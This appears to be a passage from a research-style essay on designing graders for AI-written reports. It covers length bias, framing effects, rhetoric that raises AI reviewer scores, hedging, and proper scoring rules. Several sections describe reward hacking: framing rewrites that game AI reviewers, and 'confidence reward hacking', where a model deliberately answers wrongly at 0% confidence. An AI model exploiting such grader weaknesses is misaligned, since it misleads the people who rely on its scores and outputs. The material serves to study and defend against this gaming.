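DeBERTa, the oldest, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of about the same length. It scored 83.7% by choosing the longer solution, which was always the correct one in this test. When the researchers removed the signal for length from the model's internal activations, its score fell to 46.6%. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. An auditor who repeats this test should add verbose wrong solutions, so that a grader can't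 score well just by favouring length.

Fein and colleagues aim for "the absence of length-driven reward differences when answer correctness is held fixed", not "global length neutrality", so that wordiness alone never makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. This is the right standard for a correctness score. A reader-benefit score can be less strict. Someone who wants only the answer is better off with 171 words than with 477, while a student who is stuck may need the longer version, especially since the rewriting prompt asked for more explanation of each step. A reader-benefit score may therefore rank the two correct solutions differently for different readers, but it should still rank both above the wrong one.

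### Rulings for each purpose

A grader scoring merit should still pay attention to bullets, because they can remove the links between claims. For example, if "Method A led by 2.1 points, but we ran each method only once, so chance may explain the gap" is split into three bullets without "but" and "so", the reader has to work out how the claims are related. Wording that leaves readers unable to tell what the work claims is also a fault of substance, so a merit grader can deduct points for it. With those exceptions, the rulings are as follows.

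| Feature | Merit score | Reader-benefit score | Score used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | No effect | Credit if they help readers find their way around a long text; none in a short answer | No credit, because a model can add them to everything |
| Bullets | No effect unless they remove links between claims | Credit for steps or parallel items; deduction if they break up an argument | Credit only if the task calls for a list |
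| Jargon | No effect if it is accurate | Credit if it is more precise and the intended readers know it; deduction if they don't | No credit; deduction if the intended readers won't know it |
| Padding | No effect | Deduction, because it wastes readers' time | Deduction for passages that add nothing, but not for word count alone |
| Added detail | Credit if it is correct and supports or limits a claim; deduction if it is wrong | Credit if it answers a question that the readers have | Credit only if the grader can check that it is correct and relevant |

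## Framing and emphasis

"Method A did better on two of the three datasets" and "Method A did worse on one of the three datasets" describe the same result if there were no ties, but the first makes method A sound better. Psychologists call such descriptions frames. Whoever specifies the grader has to decide whether it is a mistake for the grader to score the two sentences differently. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether people make a mistake when they respond differently to equivalent frames.

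### The classic result and the usual verdict

People are more likely to accept a medical treatment if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe this as a robust finding. Similar effects occur outside medicine. People rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than when it is described as "25% fat". In another experiment, participants playing research managers gave a team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed.

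The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option. But when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths (400 people would certainly die, or there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would), most chose the gamble.

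According to *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, Tversky and Kahneman argued that any theory of rational choice must include description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. Since people often break this principle, they concluded from such results that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate". If the principle also applies to graders, the two sentences about method A must get the same score.

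Kahneman added that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that cast doubt on this. In one, participants rated how lean some beef was, first from the label "85% lean" and then from the label "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the researchers showed the two labels side by side and offered a chance to revise, only 15% of participants changed their ratings. Those who had reacted to the wording thought, on average, that it was slightly reasonable to do so. Reading arguments for and against description invariance barely changed people's views, though the researchers caution that other arguments might have had more effect. These findings remove one reason for assuming that the participants were wrong to react to the wording, though they don't prove that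 the participants were right.

### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that the usual verdict, that framing effects are irrational, wrongly relies on logical equivalence instead of information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information, and it is then rational to respond to them differently.

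Two logically equivalent statements can affect a rational listener differently, even though anything that follows from one also follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie's explanation is that a speaker can't convey a fact without the listener also learning how the speaker put it. A patient learns that the doctor *said* "10% die", which is not equivalent to the doctor having said "90% survive".

The rest of the argument is Bayes' theorem. Let $C$ be a relevant background condition, for example that the treatment is safer than the usual alternative. If a speaker who must choose between frames "A" and "B" is more likely to choose "A" when $C$ is true, then hearing "A" makes $C$ more probable than hearing "B" does:

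$$P(\text{"A"} \mid C) > P(\text{"A"} \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid \text{"A"}) > P(C \mid \text{"B"})$$

Suppose that half of all new treatments are safer than the alternative, and that doctors mention survival for 80% of the safer ones and 50% of the rest, and deaths for the others. A patient who hears about survival should put the chance that the treatment is safer at $0.8/(0.8+0.5)$, or 62%, and one who hears about deaths should put it at $0.2/(0.2+0.5)$, or 29%. If doctors chose between the two wordings at random, both figures would be 50%.

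Sher and McKenzie tested whether listeners make such inferences with two cups, one full of water and one empty. They asked participants to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups were now half full, so either cup fit the request. But participants chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one. Requests for quarter-full or three-quarters-empty cups had the same effect, and questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

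*Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Nelson that measured the inference directly. Participants read that the contents of Mary's glass had changed while she was out of the room. When Mary called the glass half full, 50% of participants thought it had been full before, compared with 80% when she called it half empty.

These inferences work because speakers do choose their words this way. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the outcome. Among those who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% described the result by the number of blacks if the die had only one black side, which made three blacks more than expected. Only 36% did so if the die had five black sides.

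A frame can also reveal the speaker's attitude. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, then describe its record to a manager. The record of successes and failures was the same for both teams, but participants were much more likely to give the success rate if the team was brilliant. A manager who hears a team's success rate therefore has some reason to think well of it, beyond the number itself.

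One limit of this explanation, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, is that a frame carries no information in an experiment that assigns frames at random. But participants don't know about the random assignment, so it may be reasonable for them to respond as they would in an ordinary conversation. The explanation is also weaker for the disease problem, where both programmes have the same kind of wording. It is unclear why describing outcomes as lives saved would imply a recommendation of the certain option in particular, and McKenzie and colleagues say that the relevance of leaked information to such problems is not well established.

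Framing effects can also fade when listeners already know what they would have learned from the frame. When a hypothesis says that people with one trait also have another, participants think someone with both traits supports it better than someone with neither. But if it is rephrased as the logically equivalent claim that people without the second trait also lack the first, participants tend to think the person with neither supports it better. Sher and McKenzie's explanation is that speakers usually mention whatever is rare, and that finding two rare things together is stronger evidence of a link. The effect virtually disappeared when the hypotheses were about psychosis and HIV and the experimenters reminded participants which conditions were rare.

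### Whether a frame is a kind of testimony

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on other grounds. People's values can conflict, as in Sartre's story of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. In McKenzie and colleagues' summary of Bermúdez's view, a rational person considers such a choice from several perspectives, and different frames can bring these out.

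A vague rubric creates a similar problem for a grader. This example is adapted from one McKenzie and colleagues give about imprecise values. Suppose a rubric specifies only that evidence counts two to three times as much as clarity. A report with 5 points for evidence and 5 for clarity then beats one with 4 and 6, whatever the exact weight. Against a report with 4 and 7.5, the first report wins by half a point if the weight is 3 and loses by half a point if the weight is 2. The rubric doesn't determine which of these two is better, so a grader that chooses between them based on wording hasn't broken any rule. The specifier can prevent this by setting an exact weight.

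In *Framing provides reasons*, Levy (2022) replied to Bermúdez with a different defence, which builds on Sher and McKenzie's work. He argues that frames provide implicit testimony and that rational people will change their preferences in response. On this view, a doctor who says "90% survive" is also vouching for the treatment, and a patient who takes that into account is no more irrational than one who follows the doctor's explicit advice.

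*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) partly supports this view. If frames work like testimony, listeners should discount a frame when the speaker has a motive to mislead. They should also discount it when the speaker had little choice of frame, because it then reveals little about what the speaker thinks. Across six experiments with 1,211 people, the framing effect consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competing instead of cooperating, but limiting the speaker's choice reduced it only occasionally.

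Fisher's analysis suggests another doubt. She argues that the extra information isn't part of what the sentence means, and that listeners only treat it as more probable. When Mary says "half empty", she commits herself only to the current water level. If the glass turns out to have started empty, her listeners can't accuse her of having said otherwise. So a frame, unlike ordinary testimony, doesn't give listeners a claim they can hold the speaker responsible for.

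A frame can pass on a stereotype that the writer doesn't believe and is even trying to oppose. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences like "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which affirm equality but treat boys as the standard. Participants read a short report that girls and boys perform equally well, and then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't name such sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do just as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading that boys do just as well as girls. The effect was smaller, 51% against 29%, among participants who did name the sentences. People who were better at working out what such sentences imply were also more likely to go along with the implication.

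Levy could reply, as he did about nudges, that explicit testimony can mislead too. That is a fair defence of patients who have little other evidence, but a weaker defence of a grader that has the evidence.

### When a grader may use a frame

A grader may draw conclusions from how a writer frames a result only as long as that choice is informative, and it should check the evidence directly where it can. The table applies this to the sentence "Method A did worse on one of the three datasets."

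| Situation | What the choice of frame reveals | What the grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the wording freely, and the report gives no figures | Perhaps that the writer expected method A to win everywhere, or thinks the loss matters | Treat it as weak evidence and ask for the figures |
| The report gives the result for each dataset | Little about the result that the figures don't show | Score the figures |
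| The journal requires authors to report losses in this form | Nothing about this result | Ignore the wording |
| A language model chose the wording to raise the score | What the model has learned that graders like | Ignore the wording |

In the second case, the frame may still reflect something that isn't in the report. The team may mention the loss because it has seen method A do poorly on phone calls before. That is a good reason to look closely at the phone result, but not to deduct points, because the report contains no such evidence. The fourth case is becoming common as writers use language models to revise their work. Like other cues, a frame loses its value once writers aim at the score.

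Ghasemi and colleagues' results suggest that even people don't always ignore a frame when the speaker had no real choice, so a specifier shouldn't assume that an AI grader will. It is safer to complete the wording before the grader sees it. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment on the disease problem in which the framing effect disappeared once the certain option mentioned both the 200 people who would be saved and the 400 who would not. The equivalent for method A is "better on two datasets and worse on one". A reader-benefit score can reward a writer who gives both halves unprompted, because the manager then doesn't have to work out the missing one.

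Emphasis raises the same issue even when the wording doesn't change. If a report puts the email result first, readers will infer that the writer considers it the most important. A merit grader doesn't need that hint, because it can read all three results.

### An experiment with 120 conference papers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, measured which kinds of framing affect AI reviewers most. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six ranges of human rating, so that weak and strong papers were equally represented. They removed the authors' names and had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite each paper along six dimensions, once in a "positive" and once in a "negative" direction. Each rewrite started from the original paper.

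This produced 2,880 papers. Further experiments combined or repeated the changes, bringing the total to 4,200 papers, including the originals. Five models then reviewed the papers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used the conference's rating scale, on which 6 means a paper is acceptable.

The table shows the average change in the overall rating compared with the original paper. The last column is the difference between the positive and negative versions.

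| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version | Change, positive | Change, negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on reported comparisons and patterns | Less emphasis on the method's advantage | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | More assertive about claims and novelty | More cautious about both | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | Broader, within what the evidence supports | Narrower, tied to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
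| Contributions | Listed and signposted | Woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The gap between opposite rewrites best measures each dimension's effect, because rewriting in either direction can itself change a score. Plainer technical language, for instance, raised ratings slightly instead of lowering them. The near-zero result for vocabulary suggests that simpler words don't hurt a paper's ratings from these reviewers. For novelty and scope, cautious writing lowered ratings more than assertive writing raised them.

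These gaps are small on a scale that goes up to 10, but they matter near the acceptance threshold. The positive version was more likely than the negative one to be rated at least 6, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. For each of these three dimensions, the positive version scored higher on average for more than 100 of the 120 papers.

Human ratings of the original papers didn't predict how much framing would help, but the AI reviewer's first rating seemed to predict it very well. Under the standard prompt, positive evidence framing added an average of 1.05 points to papers the reviewer had first rated from 1 to 3 and subtracted 0.19 points from those it had rated from 8 to 10. Li and colleagues warn that this may be partly regression to the mean. Most papers got only one review from each model under each prompt, so some ratings were low by chance,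 and a second review would have been higher even without any rewriting. An auditor who sorts papers by first score can easily mistake that increase for an effect of the wording.

Making all six positive changes at once did not reliably raise a paper's rating. Under the standard prompt, the combined rewrites by Opus 4.8 gained 0.29 points on average, while those by GPT-5.5 gained only 0.02. A second round of rewriting raised the Opus gain to 0.41, and a third added little. On average, giving the rewriting model a review of its first attempt worked no better than having it rewrite the paper again.

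### What the strict prompt changed

Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with a stricter prompt, in which they required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93. The stricter prompt also brought the models' ratings closer to human ratings. The human average for the original papers was 4.78, while the five models' averages ranged from 5.2 to 7.7 under the standard prompt and from 4.3 to 6.5 under the strict one.

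But the strict prompt didn't make the reviewers less sensitive to framing. Li and colleagues conclude that it had no consistent effect on sensitivity, partly because the average change across all twelve kinds of rewrite was close to zero under both prompts (+0.003 and +0.020). That average is a poor measure of sensitivity, because gains from positive versions cancel out losses from negative ones. The gaps between the two versions are more informative:

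| Dimension | Gap under the standard prompt | Gap under the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The gain from positive evidence framing rose from 0.20 under the standard prompt to 0.38 under the strict one, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The strict prompt told reviewers to look for concrete evidence, so they may have responded more to the positive versions, which made the evidence more prominent. Ratings under the standard prompt were also already high, which may have left less room to rise. Either way, someone specifying a grader can't rely on an instruction to ignore presentation, even if it makes the scores look more realistic.

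### How much of the movement was deserved

The experiment's main weakness is that the rewritten papers may not have made quite the same claims as the originals. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, reported values, findings and scientific meaning, but didn't require each sentence to keep its meaning. The models could reorganise the text, edit captions and tables, and change how the paper interpreted its results. Automatic checks protected items such as citations, equations, code and links to figures, but couldn't detect whether a claim had become stronger or weaker.

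A model might rewrite "Method A scored 2.1 points higher on average over three datasets" to sound more cautious. "On these three datasets, method A's average score was 2.1 points higher" keeps the same claim, but "Method A may have a small advantage on some datasets" weakens it and omits the figure, so a reviewer would rightly see a smaller contribution. A negative version that plays down comparisons could also make it harder to tell how well the method worked.

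The results don't show whether the reviewers were responding properly to altered claims or mistaking confidence for merit. Framing had the largest effects where a rewrite is most likely to alter the claims, and almost none where the rewrite changed only vocabulary and syntax, but we would expect this in either case. Opus 4.8 generally produced a wider gap between positive and negative versions than the other rewriting model did, perhaps because it was better at framing or perhaps because it strayed further from the original.

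Reviewers' separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution are better evidence that some of the score changes were undeserved. For novelty and evidence framing, the gaps between versions were larger in soundness and contribution than in presentation. A bolder claim might deserve more credit for its contribution, but it shouldn't get a higher soundness rating on the same evidence, because a cautious claim is easier to support. If the assertive versions did overstate their results, their soundness ratings should have fallen. For scope, the narrower versions lost points mainly on contribution. That loss is easier to defend, although whether cautious scope should earn credit is a separate question.

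Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, also found that revising only a paper's presentation raises its scores from AI reviewers. They argue that ordinary polishing doesn't explain the gain, and that even if the papers did become clearer, reviewers can acknowledge this without rating the science more highly.

To find out how much of the change in scores in Li and colleagues' experiment was deserved, researchers could have experts list the claims, evidence and stated limits in each version without seeing the other, then keep only the pairs whose lists match. If the gap for evidence framing stayed near 0.59 in those pairs, the reviewers would be rewarding emphasis. If it fell close to zero, they would mostly be responding to changes in what the papers claimed.

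## Caveats, stated limits and confidence

AI reviewers rated papers lower when a rewrite narrowed the papers' stated scope. Telling a grader to ignore caveats would be a poor remedy, because a caveat usually changes the claim. For example, if method A beats method B on emails and chat logs but scores lower on phone transcripts, the claim that A beats B on all customer messages is false until it is limited to emails and chat logs. A grader that ignored the caveat would give the false claim and the true one the same merit score.

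A merit grader that can read the figures still needs the writer's caveats. An average lead of 2.1 points looks the same whether the team ran each method once or fifty times, so the grader can't tell from the figures alone how much chance may have contributed. When the figures do show a limit, a conclusion that ignores it is still an error in the work.

### Reach, confidence and untested conditions

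Honest scoping means saying accurately how far a claim reaches, how sure the writer is and what the writer did not test. A grader has to check each of these differently:

- **Reach** is the set of cases that a claim covers. "On these three datasets" covers less than "on customer messages". The grader can compare the claim with the evidence and see whether it goes too far.
- **Confidence** is how likely the writer thinks the claim is to be true, as in "we think there is a 70% chance that method A would lead again if we repeated the tests." A single repeat can't show whether 70% was right, but a grader with many such statements can count how often the writer's claims hold up.
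- **Untested conditions** are facts about the study, such as "we ran each method once per dataset and tested no others." The grader can check them against the team's records.

A claim's scope and the writer's confidence in it vary independently, since a writer can be certain of a narrow claim and doubtful about a broad one. The word "may" often leaves unclear which is being qualified. "Method A may be better" could mean that it is better on some datasets, that the team doubts its result, or that nobody has run enough tests. A grader has good reason to prefer wording that makes the intended meaning clear.

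The merit score should be highest when the scope of a claim matches the evidence. A team that tests thirty datasets but draws a conclusion about only three is withholding a finding that its evidence supports, so its paper may deserve fewer points for its contribution.

### An order for hedged and flat answers

For questions with a known answer, Fein and colleagues propose an order that a competent reward model should follow. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ an added expression of uncertainty. Then the rewards should satisfy

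$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

An unhedged correct answer ranks highest because needless doubt may lead a reader to ignore good information or waste time checking it. A hedged correct answer ranks above a hedged wrong one because hedging doesn't make up for being wrong. A hedged wrong answer ranks above an unhedged wrong one because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check before acting.

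The preference for flat correct answers over hedged ones is the most disputable part, because it assumes that the doubt was needless. A doctor who says "your ankle isn't broken" when only an X-ray could settle the question is lucky if the ankle turns out to be fine. "It probably isn't broken, but we need an X-ray to be sure" would have been better advice, and a grader scoring how well the evidence supports an answer should rank it higher. In the report on methods A and B, the carefully limited version should also beat the plain one, because its caveat adds a relevant fact. The preference for flat answers is safest when the writer had good grounds for certainty and the hedge adds no information.

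Fein and colleagues tested the order on questions from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is", then scored both kinds with five reward models.

| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beat the same answer stated flatly (range over four benchmarks) | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged |
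|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27% to 39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2% to 10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3% to 24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6% to 63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1% to 10% | 27.1 points |

All five models scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers. When the correct answer was hedged, models scored it above an unhedged wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one almost three-quarters of the time.

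The four newer reward models, which have no answer key, rewarded a flat tone even when they failed to identify the correct answer. On questions where they ranked a wrong answer above the correct one, they still preferred the flat version of the correct answer in 79% to 100% of cases on every benchmark, again except for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. The results don't fit the explanation that these models prefer flat answers only when they can tell that the answers are right.

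In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. An ideal model would favour high confidence only for correct answers. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the signal for hedging from the models' internal activations nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty, so this bias seems easier to correct than most. But the researchers expressed doubt in these tests by attaching a stock phrase to the answers, and a reward model might respond differently to a hedge that gives a reason.

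*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the LLM judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for wording that showed how sure the writer was, and most of all for wording that expressed doubt.

### How a scoring rule can reward honesty

An order leaves open how large the gaps between scores should be, and those gaps determine when a writer gains by hedging. Suppose a flat correct answer scores $a$ points more than a hedged one, and a flat wrong answer scores $b$ points less than a hedged one. A writer with a chance $p$ of being right expects to gain $pa$ and lose $(1-p)b$ by dropping the hedge, so dropping it pays only if

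$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If dropping a hedge raises the score of a correct claim as much as it lowers the score of a wrong one, writers should drop it whenever they are more than 50% sure. If the loss is three times the gain, they should drop it only when they are more than 75% sure.

When writers can state their confidence as a number, a grader can use a proper scoring rule, which gives writers their best expected score when they state the confidence they actually have. The best-known example is quadratic loss, also called the Brier score, where lower is better. If a writer states confidence $q$, the loss is $(q-y)^2$, where $y=1$ if the answer is right and $y=0$ if it is wrong.

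Take a writer with a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an expected loss of

$$0.6 \times (0.6-1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.6-0)^2 = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24$$

Stating 95% gives

$$0.6 \times (0.95-1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.95-0)^2 = 0.0015 + 0.361 = 0.3625$$

The exaggeration lowers the loss slightly when the answer is right but raises it much more when the answer is wrong. In general, the expected loss is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, where $p$ is the writer's real confidence and $q$ is the stated confidence. Misstating confidence changes only the second term, which is zero only when $q = p$. Understating confidence by 35 points therefore raises the expected loss exactly as much as overstating it by 35.

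Quadratic loss can also reproduce the order for hedged and flat answers. If a flat answer counts as 95% confidence and a hedged one as 60%, the losses are 0.0025 for flat correct, 0.16 for hedged correct, 0.36 for hedged wrong and 0.9025 for flat wrong. But if a hedged answer counts as 30%, it loses 0.49 when correct and 0.09 when wrong, so the wrong answer scores better.

Quadratic loss rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly, but not for answering correctly. A model could achieve a perfect loss of zero by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and find that it can arise in training on realistic datasets.

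As one remedy, Damani and colleagues proposed adding a point for being correct. The reward is then $1-(1-q)^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. An honest writer, who sets $q = p$, expects $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is 0.36 at 60%, while deliberate failure earns nothing. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the writer gains by trying to be right as well as by being honest about the chance of success.

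Tan and colleagues prove that this reward is safe only if the quadratic part counts no more than the point for correctness. If the quadratic part counts double, an honest writer with a 30% chance of being right expects $0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.12$, and would do better to fail on purpose.

These rules require someone to check whether the answer was right, which is hard for most research reports. An auditor could repeat a sample of the experiments. If a writer was 95% confident in each of twenty claims, about one should fail. If eight fail, only 60% were right, and a grader should stop giving credit for that writer's confidence.

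### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model graded this way scores best by never admitting ignorance, because a guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

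Two systems might each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the rest, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 40 wrong. With one point per correct answer, the guesser wins 60 to 50, although it gives users 40 false answers and the other system gives none. If the grader deducted a point for each error, the guesser would lose 20 to 50.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives partial credit, but suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. So replacing an answer key with a rubric doesn't remove the problem unless the rubric specifies how to score admissions of ignorance.

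Right-or-wrong grading can also penalise an answer for being only as specific as the evidence allows. If a system has only enough information to place someone's birthday in autumn, "sometime in autumn" is true and may be useful. A grader that accepts only the exact date gives that answer no credit, but gives a guess of "September 30" a point if it happens to be correct.

Their proposal is to tell the system how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

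$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

An error loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A grader that doesn't know which threshold its readers would choose can average the scores over many thresholds. It counts a writer as having answered at every threshold below the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that such averages give writers no reason to misstate their confidence or fail on purpose. Weighting the thresholds by $2(1-t)$ gives the reward from the previous section, which is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for an error.

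*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version for *Nature*, gives a real case. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

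The next test was whether stating the scoring rule in the question would give developers more reason to reduce false answers. It used a safeguard that requires a model to answer twice and decline if the answers disagree. The table shows average scores before and after adding this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Accuracy, scoring rule stated | Score when an error costs 1 point, rule stated |
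|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions didn't mention the scoring rule, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. When the questions did mention the rule, the safeguard improved every score. The middle column is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the safeguard there so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues would reply that a system can adapt this way only if it knows the rule. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by answering "I don't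 know" to every question.

Telling a system the scoring rule tests whether it can follow the rule, but ordinary users rarely specify a confidence threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tested commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents without telling them the scoring rule. It deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. Testing this way shows how cautious a product is by default. Anyone specifying a grader who wants to know both what a system can do and what users will get should run both kinds of test.

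Even a stated penalty has only a partial effect. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) asked models to speed up programs under a penalty set for 90% confidence. The models left the code alone in 44.4% of the cases where they should have (53% for Claude and GPT models, 27% for Gemini models), and never did so when a real improvement was possible.

Other researchers have trained models with such penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods, TruthRL, which uses a fixed penalty of one point, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method allows finer control of the confidence target. *CalibraRL* (2026) adds a point for a correct answer or subtracts one for a wrong answer, and also applies a quadratic penalty. It bases the reward for "I don't know" on how reliable the model's other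 answers to the same question are.

Some public benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, now also distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting two more figures beside such results: a proper score for stated confidence and the share of questions the system declined. These would help a specifier tell a system that declines when it should from one that declines too often.

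### Caveats for show

A grader that gives points for caveats creates the opposite problem, because writers can add the language of doubt without having any doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this performed hesitancy. One form is a stock phrase about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers", with no explanation of what makes the question hard. Another is a vague condition, such as "it depends on how one defines causation", with no definitions to choose from. Bakhshi contrasts these with genuine markers, which indicate a degree of certainty or a source of evidence, as in "judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy."

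Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' texts averaged 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate for experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). They also averaged 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, between the experts' 0.283 and the non-experts' 0.182. The models ended 24% of their texts by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for experts.

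These figures have two important limits. First, the prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", but the human authors had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks this probably made performed hesitancy less common, but the instruction could just as easily have encouraged it. Second, a language model did the annotation, and nobody established how well its labels agreed with those of trained people.

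The classification also depends on wording, so it can't replace a check of the facts. "Probably" counts as genuine even if the writer has no evidence, and "it depends on how one defines causation" may be true and important in an essay that then compares definitions. Models in training would learn to avoid any phrases that lower their scores.

Models may not use hedging words consistently enough for a grader to learn anything from them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these values for each marker, such as "perhaps" or "it is likely". This approach is lenient, because a model could use "perhaps"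 differently from people and still count as consistent.

Within one dataset, a marker's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Low errors don't always mean that the markers are informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, yet its markers were among the least distinct from one another in the confidence they reflected.

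Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88. When the researchers excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. This suggests that whether a model hedges often carries some information, but that its choice between "probably" and "possibly" carries little. A grader shouldn't treat such words in a model's report as precise probabilities.

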